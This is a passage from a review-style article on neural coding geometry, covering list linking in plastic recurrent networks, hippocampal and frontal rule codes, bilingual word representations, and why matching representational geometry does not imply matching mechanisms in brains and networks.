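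In a separate group of 27 people, Liu and colleagues used MEG to compare brain activity before and after learning. From 685 to 775 milliseconds after an image appeared, the change in the distances between activity patterns matched each person's own order better than other people's orders. The effect was not statistically significant in the measurements from after learning alone.

Liu and colleagues conclude that people impose an order on the whole list instead of learning a separate value for each item. When they simulated learning separate values, the result was mostly the correct order with scattered, inconsistent errors. But consistent errors alone don't establish their conclusion. A person who misjudged the positions of a few items during learning, and then always chose the item they ranked higher, would also be perfectly consistent in their errors. The MEG result shows whose order the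 brain activity follows, but not whether learning about one pair changed the positions of the other items. List linking tests this more directly.

### Recalling items that are not on the screen

Miconi and Kay (2023), in *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly*, let training discover a learning rule instead of designing one. Their recurrent networks of 200 units had connections that could change during the task. In simplified form, each change was

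P ← P + m · x rᵀ,

where P is the changeable part of the connections, r is the activity entering them and x is the resulting input to the units. The network generated the signal m itself. Connections between units that were active together grew stronger when m was positive and weaker when it was negative. Gradient descent adjusted the rest of the network over thousands of lists of new items, until it could learn a list from 20 trials with neighbouring pairs.

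The trained networks could also link lists, although their training had never included this. After ten trials on A to D, ten on E to H and four on D and E, they could judge pairs across the whole order. Miconi and Kay traced how one network did it. When D and E appeared together for the first time, each trial had four steps:

1. The input weights for the two items had opposite effects, so the activity represented their difference.
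2. The network gave its answer. At the same time, its activity contained altered copies of D and E, and also of C and F, which had appeared with them on earlier trials.
3. Feedback arrived. The network strengthened the association between D and E, so that either could later bring back the other. Its activity now also contained a copy of the decision axis, the direction in state space that determined its answers.
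4. The signal m depended on whether the answer had been right. The network used it to connect the recalled items to the decision axis, which moved C and D one way along it and E and F the other.

The researchers reset the network's activity before every trial, so only its connections could have stored the association between C and D. In runs that never presented C and D together, C did not move. Items that the network recalled more strongly moved further.

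Two of the 30 training runs ended with a simpler solution that adjusted only the items on display. These networks could still do transitive inference, slightly less accurately, but failed at list linking. Success on untrained pairs from one list is therefore poor evidence that a system can reorganise what it has learned.

*AutoHebb* (Levine, van Dijk and Kay, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with feedforward networks. The simplest network that could order a single list had one layer of changeable connections and adjusted only the items on display. The simplest network that could link lists also needed a second set of changeable connections, which recalled items that had appeared with the current ones. Recurrence is therefore not necessary for this kind of recall.

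However, the two networks use recall at different times. Miconi and Kay's network recalls C to change its position. The network that Levine and colleagues analysed recalls associated items when it has to answer, and calculates a rank from the outcomes of the trials in which those items appeared.

Levine and colleagues also compared ten learning methods on linking lists, after preparing the networks only for single lists. Their best network, which generated two learning signals, got 97.6% of the important cross-list pairs right, and a version with one signal got 91.8%. Three other networks that strengthened connections between co-active units scored 76% to 84%, and five methods based on gradient descent scored 50% to 73%. Strengthening connections between co-active units seems to help with linking, but the comparison does not show that brains use recall to link lists.

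### Why a final map would miss the recall

Distances between items, measured after the lists are linked, show where the items ended up but not how they got there. A network could form a single long line by moving each list as a unit, or by recalling and moving a few items at a time over several trials. Its activity could also form that line if it recalls associated items only when it answers, without storing a revised position for each item.

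The recall is brief, happens while the network is still learning, and is hard to recognise. In Miconi and Kay's network, the correlation between a recalled item's activity and the activity the item evoked when it appeared had a magnitude below 0.1. A decoder trained on the brain's response to seeing C would probably miss a C recalled in this form. Miconi and Kay found the altered copies by using the known plasticity of every connection, which no brain recording provides.

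Researchers may be able to get around this because the network recoded the displayed items in the same form as the recalled ones. They could train a decoder on activity at the moment of the answer in trials that showed C, then test it at the same moment in trials that showed only D and E.

### Testing the explanations of relinking

Kay and colleagues' delayed-comparison networks explain how a system can use an order, but not how it joins two. The other work suggests three ways in which a learner could judge pairs across lists after seeing only D and E:

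| Explanation | Prediction for behaviour | Prediction for recordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certainty spreads each correction | People who are surer of the original lists relink them better | Items whose relations are certain move together |
| Recall allows absent items to be relearned | Items that appeared with D or E benefit first | C and F reappear in activity while D and E are on display |
| People reason through the link when asked | More distant pairs take longer and cause more errors | The positions of the items need not change |

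The elongated fMRI pattern counts against reasoning as the whole explanation, because reasoning alone would not require the items to move. Either certainty or recall could explain the pattern. Russin and colleagues' distance test could help identify reasoning in individual people, but they used it on familiar and entirely new orders, not on joined lists.

Errors near the link provide some support for recall. Miconi and Kay's network did poorly on pairs next to the linking pair, especially C and D, and monkeys have shown the same weakness. But a learner that corrected D without being certain enough of its relation to C would make this error too. The network's recall also loosely resembles replay, in which the hippocampus reactivates patterns from earlier experience. However, replay occurs spontaneously and often outside a task, whereas the network recalled items at a fixed step in each trial.

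The explanations' predictions differ most clearly after a single linking trial. If recall works as it does in Miconi and Kay's network, that trial should move C but not B, because only C had appeared with D. If certainty also covers relations that people have only inferred, B should move too. An experiment could test B against items from the other list immediately after that trial, before further trials allow the change to spread.

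## Concepts, rules and word meanings in the hippocampus and frontal cortex

Even an arbitrary list of pictures has an order, but many other things that people and animals learn, such as which rule applies or what a word means, do not. These can still have coding axes. If neural activity lies on one side of a boundary under one rule and on the other side under another, the direction across the boundary is the axis for the rule. A readout trained in one situation may then detect the rule in a different one.

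### A hidden rule in monkeys

In the experiment by Bernardi and colleagues, monkeys had to keep track of which of two sets of rules applied, with no cue on the screen. On each trial, a monkey held down a button and saw one of four images. It had to release the button for two of the images and keep holding it for the other two. A correct response earned a drink for only two of the four images. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct action reversed for every image without warning, and two images also switched between rewarded and unrewarded. Each set of rules was a context, so the four images and two contexts made eight conditions.

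The monkeys usually got the first image after a change wrong. They then did better than chance on images they had not yet seen under the new rules, so they must have inferred that the whole set had changed instead of relearning each image separately.

The researchers recorded 629 neurons in the hippocampus and 749 in two frontal areas, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. For each variable, they tested whether a linear readout worked in conditions left out of its training:

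| Time | Variable | Hippocampus | Dorsolateral prefrontal | Anterior cingulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the image | Context | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Before the image | Reward on the last trial | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Before the image | Action on the last trial | No | Yes | Yes |
| After the image | Context | Yes | No | Weakly at most |
| After the image | Reward on this trial | Yes | Yes | Yes |
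| After the image | Action on this trial | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary readout trained on all the conditions could identify the last action from hippocampal activity before the image appeared. The hippocampus therefore contained this information, but in a format that differed between conditions.

The prefrontal code for context stopped transferring just when the monkey needed it. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that this may be because the brain has to mix image and context to choose an action. Suppose image A requires a release in the first context and a hold in the second, while image B requires the reverse. If image and context had separate axes, the four combinations would form a rectangle with the two "release" conditions at opposite corners. No straight line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other, so a linear readout could not choose the action unless the brain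 first combined image and context non-linearly. The monkeys decided too quickly for the researchers to measure the geometry during the decision itself.

The recorded codes were also more flexible than a perfect box with one axis each for context, reward and action. Eight conditions can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. The researchers measured how accurately a linear readout could make each division, and they call the average accuracy shattering dimensionality. It was 0.70 to 0.75 before the image and 0.88 to 0.89 after it. Simulated box-shaped codes with the same transfer scores had lower averages. Distorting a box can let a readout separate corners it previously could not, while the edges stay close enough to parallel for transfer. A population can therefore support generalisation and still let a readout learn arbitrary responses to particular combinations.

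The transferred context readout was less accurate before errors than before correct responses, by 0.11 in the hippocampus and 0.07 in each frontal area. Ordinary decoding accuracy did not fall significantly. This suggests that errors depend more on the format of the context code than on how much information it contains. The evidence is weak, because ordinary decoding accuracy still fell by 0.05 to 0.07, almost as much as transfer accuracy did in the frontal areas, and the estimates for ordinary decoding were about three times as uncertain.

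The monkeys had also experienced every condition many times, so the held-out conditions were new only to the readout. Bernardi and colleagues propose a stronger test, in which monkeys would learn a new cue for each context with only three of its four conditions. If the geometry supports real generalisation, the monkeys should apply the cue correctly the first time it appears with the fourth condition.

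### Networks trained on related tasks

Bernardi and colleagues also trained artificial networks. The first, a feedforward network, classified handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as larger than 4 or not. In its last hidden layer, only these two of the 35 possible divisions of the digits transferred above chance, although an ordinary readout could decode almost any of them (average accuracy 0.96). Training had given the two required variables a format that allowed transfer, as the theories of multitask learning would predict.

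Another network learned a simulated version of the monkeys' task from rewards. The results varied between training runs, but the researchers report that in "a considerable fraction of runs", context, reward and action had transferable codes before the image appeared. Neither the network's inputs nor its required outputs specified the context, so it had to infer the context from the sequence of events. In related simulations, the code for reward became more transferable when the context changed more often. This makes sense, because an unexpected lack of reward is the main sign that the rules have changed.

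The network resembled the monkeys' frontal areas more than the hippocampus, where the last action did not transfer. Bernardi and colleagues checked only whether the same variables transferred in both systems, which is a much looser test than whether the distances between all eight conditions were similar.

### When people infer the rule

A pedestrian who knows that people in a country drive on the left can work out which way to look on a village road there, even if they have visited only its cities. In *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024) looked for the neural basis of such inference in people with epilepsy who had electrodes implanted in their brains for medical reasons.

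Courellis's dissertation (2025) describes the experiment in detail. Seventeen patients learned whether to press a left or right button for each of four images, with correct answers worth 5 or 25 cents. Every 15 to 32 trials, the correct button changed for all four images without a signal. A patient who understood this could switch all four responses after a single error, whereas one who treated the images separately would have to relearn each one.

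Patients usually did two sessions, each with new images. In a break of about four minutes between them, the researchers explained the hidden structure of the task. Three patients inferred the rule in both sessions, five only after the explanation, and four in neither session. The researchers left the other five out of this comparison.

The recordings covered 2,694 neurons in six regions, including 494 in the hippocampus. Only the hippocampus represented several variables at once in a transferable format, and only in sessions where patients inferred the rule. The transferable code for context was absent on error trials. Patients who did not infer the rule still answered accurately by the end of each block, so knowing the right answers does not alone explain the change in geometry.

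The geometry was similar whether patients had worked out the rule themselves or learned it from the explanation. But with only three patients in one group and five in the other, moderate differences between learning from experience and learning from instruction could easily have gone unnoticed. The four patients who heard the explanation but did not use it are an important comparison, because they also had a second session and more practice.

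The human and monkey results match for the hippocampus but differ for the frontal cortex. Training may partly explain the difference. The monkeys were experts before recording began, whereas the patients learned new images within sessions of about 20 minutes, and frontal codes may take longer to develop. The two studies also recorded from partly different frontal areas. Samborska and colleagues (2022) trained mice on problems with the same structure but different physical layouts, and found that prefrontal neurons generalised across problems while hippocampal neurons were more specific to each one. The hippocampus represents places, so a change of layout may affect it more than a change of picture. Together, these experiments do not support the idea that one area always holds the general code.

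### Tasks built from shared parts

A brain could also reuse parts of one task in another. Suppose an animal must report a shape's colour by looking left or right in one task, its colour by looking up or down in a second, and the shape itself by looking left or right in a third. If colour, shape and each pair of movements had their own subspaces, the brain could do all three tasks by connecting different subspaces. With five features and four kinds of response, nine subspaces would be enough for 20 tasks.

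Tafazoli and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, using monkeys that switched between three related tasks. The tasks shared subspaces for stimulus features and for movements. During a task, activity in the relevant sensory subspace led to activity in the relevant motor subspace. The pairing depended on which task the monkey believed it was doing, and the monkeys updated this belief gradually when the task changed.

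This arrangement differs from the orthogonal codes that Flesch and colleagues found in people judging trees, a task in which each feature mattered in only one context. Tafazoli and colleagues studied tasks with common parts, so a shared code could save effort. Earlier artificial networks that reused components across tasks motivated their study, but their evidence comes from monkeys.

Some populations may encode a feature and its context in different neurons. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, asked 16 patients to compare pairs of pictures according to five questions, such as which object was bigger. Among 3,109 neurons, Bausch and colleagues identified 597 whose activity depended on the picture and 200 whose activity depended on the context, which they describe as largely distinct populations. A readout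 from picture neurons whose activity does not depend on the question would work for all five questions.

This kind of transfer does not require specialised neurons. Most of the neurons that Bernardi and colleagues recorded in monkeys responded to mixtures of variables. Rotating a box-shaped code in state space changes every neuron's responses, but a readout rotated with the code transfers between conditions exactly as before.

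### A shared axis or a mapping between codes

Two codes can have the same internal structure without allowing a readout to transfer. The following invented example uses two neurons that represent four meanings. Activity is relative to each neuron's average, so it can be negative. In English, the first neuron separates living things from objects and the second separates large things from small ones. The Spanish code is the English one after a quarter turn:

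| Meaning | English position | Spanish position | English "living" readout applied to Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | (3, −1) | (1, 3) | Living |
| Horse | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | Not living |
| Cup | (−3, −1) | (1, −3) | Living |
| House | (−3, 1) | (−1, −3) | Not living |

All the distances between meanings are the same in both languages. For example, dog and horse are 2 units apart, and dog and cup are 6. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) would therefore give a perfect score. But the English readout, which labels a word "living" when the first neuron is above 0, labels only half of the Spanish words correctly, because in Spanish that neuron is above 0 for small things.

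A mapping solves the problem. If R is the quarter turn, x an English pattern and w an English readout, the Spanish pattern is Rx, and

w·x = (Rw)·(Rx).

The readout for Spanish is therefore Rw, which here uses the second neuron instead of the first and classifies all four words correctly. The brain could rotate the readout this way or rotate the Spanish pattern back before reading it, but either way it has to learn R first. Without noise, k independent pairs of matching patterns are enough to determine a linear mapping in k dimensions, and the same mapping then works for every other readout and word in that space.

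A shared axis needs no such learning, but changes made for one condition can affect the other, as with the sprints and marathons. Whether a mapping protects against this interference depends on where the rotated code lies. In the example, both languages use the same plane, so Spanish words still activate English readouts and produce wrong outputs. If Spanish used a plane at right angles to the English one, every English readout would be 0 for every Spanish word. The distances within each language would be the same in both cases.

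### Tracking an avatar and its prey

Chericoni and colleagues found evidence for both kinds of sharing in 726 hippocampal neurons from 21 people chasing prey on a screen. About 29% of the neurons tracked the position of the person's avatar, 26% the position of the prey they were chasing and 19% that of a second prey they were ignoring. Many neurons tracked more than one of these, and they did not form separate groups for each. At the population level, the three codes mostly occupied different subspaces.

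A linear mapping could nevertheless translate between the codes. For places left out of the fitting, the avatar's code explained 29% of the variation in the chased prey's code. The figure between the two prey was the highest, at 85%. Yet transfer between the two prey was the worst. A left–right readout trained on the chased prey scored only 0.26 on the ignored one, compared with 0.73 for transfer from the avatar to the chased prey.

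It may seem surprising that a readout could transfer at all between subspaces that are nearly at right angles. But a left–right readout uses only one direction, and a small component in common can be enough. If the average patterns for left and right are D apart, the noise has a standard deviation of σ in every direction, and the two coding axes are at an angle θ, a readout with a well-placed threshold has an accuracy of

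F(D cos θ / 2σ),

where F is the cumulative normal distribution. With D = 5σ, the readout is 99% accurate in the condition it was trained on. It is still 74% accurate when the other axis is 75° away, falling to 50% at 90° and 26% at 105°. Scores like those of Chericoni and colleagues could therefore come from axes only 15° on either side of a right angle. An accuracy of 0.73 means that the codes have something in common, but they need not be close to parallel.

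The transfer may also partly reflect how people played. A person who is catching up with prey keeps the avatar near it and usually looks at one or the other. The researchers sorted neural activity by where each item was, so neurons that tracked only the avatar would still seem to carry some information about the chased prey. Readouts trained on gaze position showed a similar pattern, with accuracies of 0.79 for the avatar, 0.62 for the chased prey and 0.44 for the ignored prey, the last not reliably different from chance. A task in which the avatar and the prey moved independently would be a better test of the shared code.

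### Word meanings in two languages

Yan, Chavez and colleagues (2026), in *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations*, recorded hippocampal neurons in four people who had learned both English and Spanish by about age five. Dolan (2026), in *Bilingual brains use a shared neural map to translate meaning across languages*, reports that all four listened to about two hours of matched stories and podcasts. Two of them also read 99 short phrases aloud and held conversations in each language.

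Yan (2026), in *The tower that never fell*, found that usually no more than a few percent of neurons responded similarly to a word and its translation, such as "earth" and "tierra". The majority responded most strongly to different kinds of meaning in the two languages. The distances between the population's responses to different words were much more consistent across languages. If two English words evoked similar patterns, their Spanish translations tended to do so too.

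Nearly the same neurons encoded both languages, to nearly the same degree, but along different readout axes. Dolan describes how the researchers could rotate the patterns for a group of related English words to predict the response to a Spanish word they had left out. This kind of sharing needs a mapping. The successful prediction shows that one rotation works for more than the words used to find it. But the researchers calculated that rotation themselves, and the recordings do not show that the hippocampus, or an area that receives its signals, performs it when a person translates.

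Yan and colleagues suggest that separate axes may help to prevent interference between languages, but their separation alone is not enough to establish this. As the invented example shows, the rotation would help if it moved Spanish into directions that English readouts ignore, but a rotation within the same plane could increase confusion.

The study was also small, and English and Spanish are related languages. Dolan adds that one patient was under general anaesthesia, after surgery to remove part of a temporal lobe, although that patient's data largely matched the others'. *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (Chen et al., 2026) extends the main result to unrelated languages. This fMRI study of people who speak English and Chinese found that the two languages had largely similar representations of meaning, with finer differences that depended on the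 language being read. Because fMRI pools signals from many neurons, this similarity could exist even if individual neurons behaved as differently between languages as those in the hippocampus.

The researchers compared the hippocampal recordings with mBERT, a language model trained on text in many languages. Distances between words in the model resembled those in the brain for both languages, and the model also combined a shared geometry with distinct readout axes. However, words with similar spellings, such as "universe" and "universo", were more alike in mBERT than their meanings alone would explain, whereas hippocampal activity seemed to depend more on meaning.

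Zada and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, also compared the two, using fMRI from people listening in English, Chinese or French. Some of the convergence may come from the languages themselves. People talk about the same world in all of them, so words for related things occur together in any language, and both a brain and a text-trained network can learn these relations.

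### Numbers in language models and maps in the entorhinal cortex

Hu and colleagues found number codes in language models that also seem to need a mapping between tasks, because the codes for different tasks correlated highly but overlapped little. One exception was the pair of tasks that involved naming the number before or after a given one, whose codes had an overlap of 0.36 to 0.42. The codes for tasks about odd and even numbers or prime numbers correlated less with the rest, so a linear mapping captures them less well.

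These correlations are hard to interpret because Hu and colleagues report a shuffled baseline only for the Procrustes error. If an analysis compared 45 patterns per task and kept 20 components from each, the average squared correlation between unrelated data sets would be 20/44, or about 0.45. Correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 correspond to squared values of about 0.64 to 0.81. A real linear relationship is likely, but it may be weaker than the raw correlations suggest.

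Hu and colleagues also found that the axis separating odd from even numbers was almost at right angles to the magnitude axis (88.8°), while the axis for primes was tilted towards it (68.8°). They attribute the tilt to non-primes becoming more common as numbers grow. Among the numbers 1 to 9, for example, odd and even numbers both average 5, but primes average 4.25 and composites (4, 6, 8 and 9) average 6.75. A pure magnitude code would therefore partly separate primes from composites, but would not separate the averages for odd and even numbers. The angles may therefore reflect the choice of numbers as much as how the model organises concepts.

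Mark and colleagues looked for shared structure in the human entorhinal cortex, which provides much of the input to the hippocampus. People learned networks of linked pictures, and entorhinal fMRI patterns generalised between networks with the same structure but different pictures. Their measure, subspace generalisation, gives stronger evidence of a common code than matching distances do, because it compares the same voxels. But it only tests whether activity varies mainly along the same directions in both tasks, so corresponding places in the two networks need not evoke the same pattern. In the invented example, if the Spanish code were the English code rotated by half a turn, subspace generalisation would be perfect, but the English readout would misclassify every Spanish word.

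### Which studies compared brains with networks

Much of this evidence comes from only one kind of system:

| Study | Brain data | Artificial network | Basis of the comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bernardi and colleagues | Monkey neurons | Trained on a version of the task | Which variables transferred |
| Courellis and colleagues | Human neurons | None | None |
| Tafazoli and colleagues | Monkey neurons | None | None |
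| Chericoni and colleagues | Human neurons | None | None |
| Yan and colleagues | Human neurons | mBERT | Distances between words and readout axes |
| Mark and colleagues | Human fMRI | None trained on the task | None |
| Hu and colleagues | None | Language models | None |

The two comparisons with hippocampal neurons have different weaknesses. Bernardi and colleagues matched the task closely but used a loose criterion for similar geometry. Yan and colleagues compared the geometry in more detail, but mBERT had learned from written text, while the patients listened and spoke. Neither study used a recurrent network that had to track context over time as a person does during a conversation.

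## When similar geometry comes from different mechanisms

Even if the distances between words are similar in mBERT and in the hippocampus, the two systems may process words differently, because different mechanisms can produce the same geometry. Systems that do the same thing can also have different geometries. Both facts follow from simple algebra and matter for the number lines in people and networks.

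### One function, many geometries

In a linear recurrent network, the function f leaves its input unchanged. Ignoring the constant b, the network follows the rule

h(t+1) = W h(t) + U x(t), with output V h(t).

Now take any invertible matrix G and build a second network with the connections GWG⁻¹, GU and VG⁻¹. If its state is G h(t), its next state is

GWG⁻¹ · G h(t) + GU x(t) = G (W h(t) + U x(t)) = G h(t+1),

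and its output is VG⁻¹ · G h(t) = V h(t). If the second network starts from G h(0), it therefore gives the same output as the first at every step, for every input. But the squared distance between two states changes from |h₁ − h₂|² to

(h₁ − h₂)ᵀ GᵀG (h₁ − h₂).

If G is a rotation or a reflection, GᵀG is the identity matrix and all distances stay the same. A uniform scaling multiplies every distance by the same factor, which does not affect the correlation between distance tables. Other choices of G can change the relative distances.

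The orthogonal arrangement from the earlier number example shows how much this can matter. Low numbers lie along x and high numbers along z, so a network can answer correctly in both contexts by adding x and z. Let G stretch the plane of x and z threefold along its diagonal:

| Number | Original state | State after G | Output of each network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 34 (low context) | (4, 0, 0) | (8, 0, 4) | 4 |
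| 39 (high context) | (0, 6, 4) | (4, 6, 8) | 4 |

The second network adds x and z and divides the sum by three. Its two coding axes are 37° apart, whereas those in the first network are at right angles, and its parallelism score is 0.8 rather than 0. A readout trained along the low-context coding axis and tested on the high numbers would be 50% accurate in the first network and 100% accurate in the second. A researcher who ran this test would conclude that only the second network generalises, although the two behave identically.

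Like the mixing of signals at the scalp, G keeps parallel lines parallel. Because G is invertible, it also never makes non-parallel lines exactly parallel, so a perfect parallelism score is more informative than an intermediate one. Most networks are not linear, but a weaker version of the argument applies to units that replace negative values with zero. There, G can multiply each unit's activity by its own positive factor, which is enough to change the distances.

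Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every optimal solution for feedforward linear networks with one hidden layer. In one example, a network learned where items belong in a hierarchy, such as a family tree of living things. They found weights that solved the task perfectly while the hidden activity for the items formed the outline of an elephant. When they moved a network at random among equally good solutions, its RSA score against another network that computed the same function fluctuated unpredictably.

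However, some solutions have a fixed geometry. If a network solves its task with the smallest possible weights, its distance table depends only on the training data, and any two such networks differ by at most a rotation or reflection. The same is true if the network instead minimises the combined size of its hidden activity and readout weights, but the table is different. Two efficient networks that compute the same function can therefore get an imperfect RSA score if they minimise different quantities.

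Braun and colleagues then asked what might push a network towards a fixed geometry. They found that robustness to noise in the weights required one, while good performance on new data and robustness to noisy inputs did not. Random changes to the readout weights cause errors that grow with the hidden activity, while random changes to the input weights cause errors that grow with the readout weights. A network can reduce its activity by increasing its readout weights, or the reverse, so the lowest total error requires a particular balance between the two.

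The exact results apply only to linear networks, but the researchers also trained a nonlinear one to recognise handwritten digits. They reshaped its hidden activity for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its answer to any training image. Ordinary training would be very unlikely to find such a solution, but its existence shows that correct answers alone do not determine the geometry. If brains and networks converge on the same geometry, something else must favour it.

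### One geometry, different dynamics

Suppose two networks have to remember a location on a screen for four time steps. Each represents the location as a point in a plane. The first network keeps the point still, so h(t+1) = h(t). The second rotates it a quarter turn at each step, so h(t+1) = R h(t), and the point returns to its starting position after four steps.

At the end of the delay, the two networks are in the same state and the same readout works for both. Because rotation preserves distances, their distance tables also match at every step in between, so running RSA separately at each moment would give a perfect match. Yet a readout trained at the start of the delay would fail in the second network one step later, and the two networks would respond differently to a brief disturbance that always pushed activity in the same direction.

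Some differences between mechanisms show up when researchers compare states across time, but others are not visible in the activity at all. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, built two linear networks whose hidden activity and outputs were identical, even with noise added to the inputs. The networks' connections differed in ways that had no effect on their current function. When both began to learn a new task, one got stuck on a plateau for a while and the other did not. Two systems with the same geometry and dynamics may therefore still differ in how they will learn.

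### Three ways to ignore irrelevant evidence

*Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) reported a well-known match between a brain and a recurrent network. Monkeys watched coloured moving dots and reported either their main direction or their main colour, depending on a cue. Information about the irrelevant feature still reached the prefrontal cortex. A recurrent network trained on the same task produced similar activity trajectories, and its connections suggested an explanation. Both features entered the network in both contexts, but its recurrent dynamics turned only the relevant one into a decision.

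Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, asked which other mechanisms could produce such data. They trained rats on an auditory version of the task. For 1.3 seconds, a rat heard pulses that came from the left or right and had a high or low pitch. In one context, it had to turn towards the side with more pulses. In the other, it had to turn right if more of the pulses were high and left if more were low. The activity of 3,495 neurons, recorded in two frontal areas of seven rats, followed trajectories much like the monkeys'. The choice axis, along which activity predicted the rat's decision, pointed in almost the same direction in both contexts (1.6° apart on average).

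The theory assumes that activity can rest anywhere along the choice axis, so the axis stores the evidence accumulated so far. A pulse pushes activity in some direction i, and the recurrent dynamics then bring it back to the axis, possibly at a new position. The total shift along the axis is s·i, where s is the selection vector, which summarises the effect of the dynamics. To solve the task, s·i must be larger when the feature is relevant. The difference between contexts has three parts:

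Δ(s·i) = s̄·Δi∥ + s̄·Δi⊥ + Δs·ī.

Here Δ is the difference between contexts and a bar marks the average over them. The input can change along the choice axis (Δi∥) or at right angles to it (Δi⊥), or the dynamics can change (Δs). In the following invented example, the first coordinate is the position on the choice axis:

| What changes with context | Pulse i when relevant / irrelevant | Selection vector s when relevant / irrelevant | Difference along the axis at once | Difference after settling |
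| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input along the axis | (1, 0) / (0, 0) | (1, 1) / (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Input at right angles to the axis | (0, 1) / (0, 0) | (1, 1) / (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Recurrent dynamics | (0, 1) / (0, 1) | (1, 1) / (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

All three mechanisms leave activity in the same place once it has settled. Finding irrelevant information in the frontal cortex does not rule out the first two, because an irrelevant pulse could also push activity in a third direction, orthogonal to s.

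The mechanisms differ in where the brain applies the context. If context changes the input, it could act in a sensory area, whereas if it changes the dynamics, it has to act in the decision area itself. The mechanisms also differ in timing. When the effect of context takes time to build up, pulses just before the decision should be less well filtered, a prediction that behavioural experiments can test.

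All the rats performed well, but their neural activity and choices differed substantially between animals. The theory predicted a specific link between the neural and behavioural differences, and Pagan and colleagues found it. They could also build recurrent networks with any mixture of the three mechanisms, whereas networks trained in the usual way covered only a small part of this range. If they had compared the rats only with trained networks, they would have missed most of the mechanisms that fitted the data.

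The monkey recordings also leave the mechanism open. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear dynamical models to prefrontal activity from monkeys doing a task of this kind. One model changed its recurrent dynamics with context, and the other made only subtle changes to its inputs. The two fitted equally well, so the 2013 network's good match to the recordings does not establish that the brain uses the same mechanism.

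### How much trained networks vary

Differences between networks trained to equal performance on the same task are called solution degeneracy. In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues reported that trained recurrent networks could share the general layout of their dynamics while differing widely in representational geometry, according to *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024). *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) showed that networks with identical training settings can reach qualitatively different solutions. The networks that solved transitive inference with a line, a V or neither are another example.

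Huang and colleagues measured this variation in 3,400 networks. Their four tasks were storing the latest input on several channels, comparing two pulses across a delay, producing sine waves and tracking position. For each version of a task, they trained 50 networks from different random starting weights until all reached a similar error. They then compared the networks' dynamics and recurrent weights, and tested how much the networks' errors varied when trials or delays were twice as long as in training.

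| Change to the task or network | Dynamics | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More complex task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Richer learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty favouring low-rank or sparse connections | More alike | More alike | More alike |

A harder task seems to allow fewer workable dynamics, but the weights that produce them vary more widely. With richer learning, networks became more alike on the trials they were trained on but less alike on longer ones, possibly because they had adapted too closely to the training trials. Similar dynamics during a task therefore don't guarantee that two networks will generalise in the same way. The four factors also affected geometry, which the researchers measured with SVCCA, differently from dynamics.

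Even training many networks may not reveal the full variety of solutions, because standard training tends to produce simple ones. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) penalised each new network if a linear model could predict its activity from that of earlier ones. The resulting networks had different geometries and passed information through a changing series of subspaces, rather than storing it in fixed points or slowly changing states. The rotating memory is a simple example of this. Some of the new networks outperformed the standard ones on difficult conditions not seen in training.

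A brain might prefer such a solution if it saves energy. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, studied linear networks that receive a number and report it after a delay τ. Keeping the weights small led to a rank-one network that held the number steadily along a single direction. Keeping the activity small led to a high-rank network that passed the number through a chain of directions and amplified it just before the answer.

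Low activity makes the memory fragile. Let x(t) be the activity evoked by an input of 1, and let q(t) describe how strongly a small disturbance at time t, in each direction, would change the final answer. In a linear network that solves the task, q(t)·x(t) = 1 throughout the delay. If the activity has a length of 0.1, the sensitivity must therefore have a length of at least 10. Adding up the squared lengths over time gives

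E_x · E_q ≥ τ²,

where E_x is the total activity and E_q the total sensitivity to noise. A network cannot make both small. This differs from the feedforward networks of Braun and colleagues, in which small weights and small activity mostly go together.

Qian and Pehlevan compared these solutions with a brain by training nonlinear networks to reproduce one signal from the motor cortex of mice, the activity along the choice axis. Networks that were moderately biased toward low activity and trained with noise best predicted a later part of the signal that was not used in training. In these networks, as in the mouse cortex, directions with little activity can strongly influence the decision. The networks with the smallest weights, which most resemble ordinary trained networks, were a worse match.

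### The case for convergence

Some researchers expect capable systems to end up with similar geometries despite this freedom. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, this happens because every good representation has to capture the structure of the world. Cao and Yamins propose a related idea, the Contravariance Principle, that harder tasks leave fewer solutions. The results of Huang and colleagues support it for dynamics. Seeing natural scenes is a much harder problem than most laboratory tasks, so vision is a good place to look for convergence.

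Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, tested whether people's visual codes are similar enough to align without any matching images. They used fMRI data from eight people who had each viewed up to 10,000 photographs. For each person, they trained a separate encoder that compressed the voxel patterns into a smaller space where repeated viewings of the same photograph landed close together. They then searched for a rotation that would align one person's space with another's, using photographs that only one of the two had seen. With no shared photographs to match, they had to rely on the shape of each space.

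The test used 515 photographs that everyone had seen but that were left out of the alignment. After rotation, one person's response to a photograph best matched another person's response to the same photograph 78% of the time. The correct photograph's average rank was 2.7, compared with 258 by chance. When the researchers fitted the alignment to matching photographs instead, a rotation did almost as well as an unrestricted linear map (average ranks of 1.68 and 1.64). People's spaces therefore seem to differ mainly by rotations, which preserve distances, and hardly at all by the stretching that G allows.

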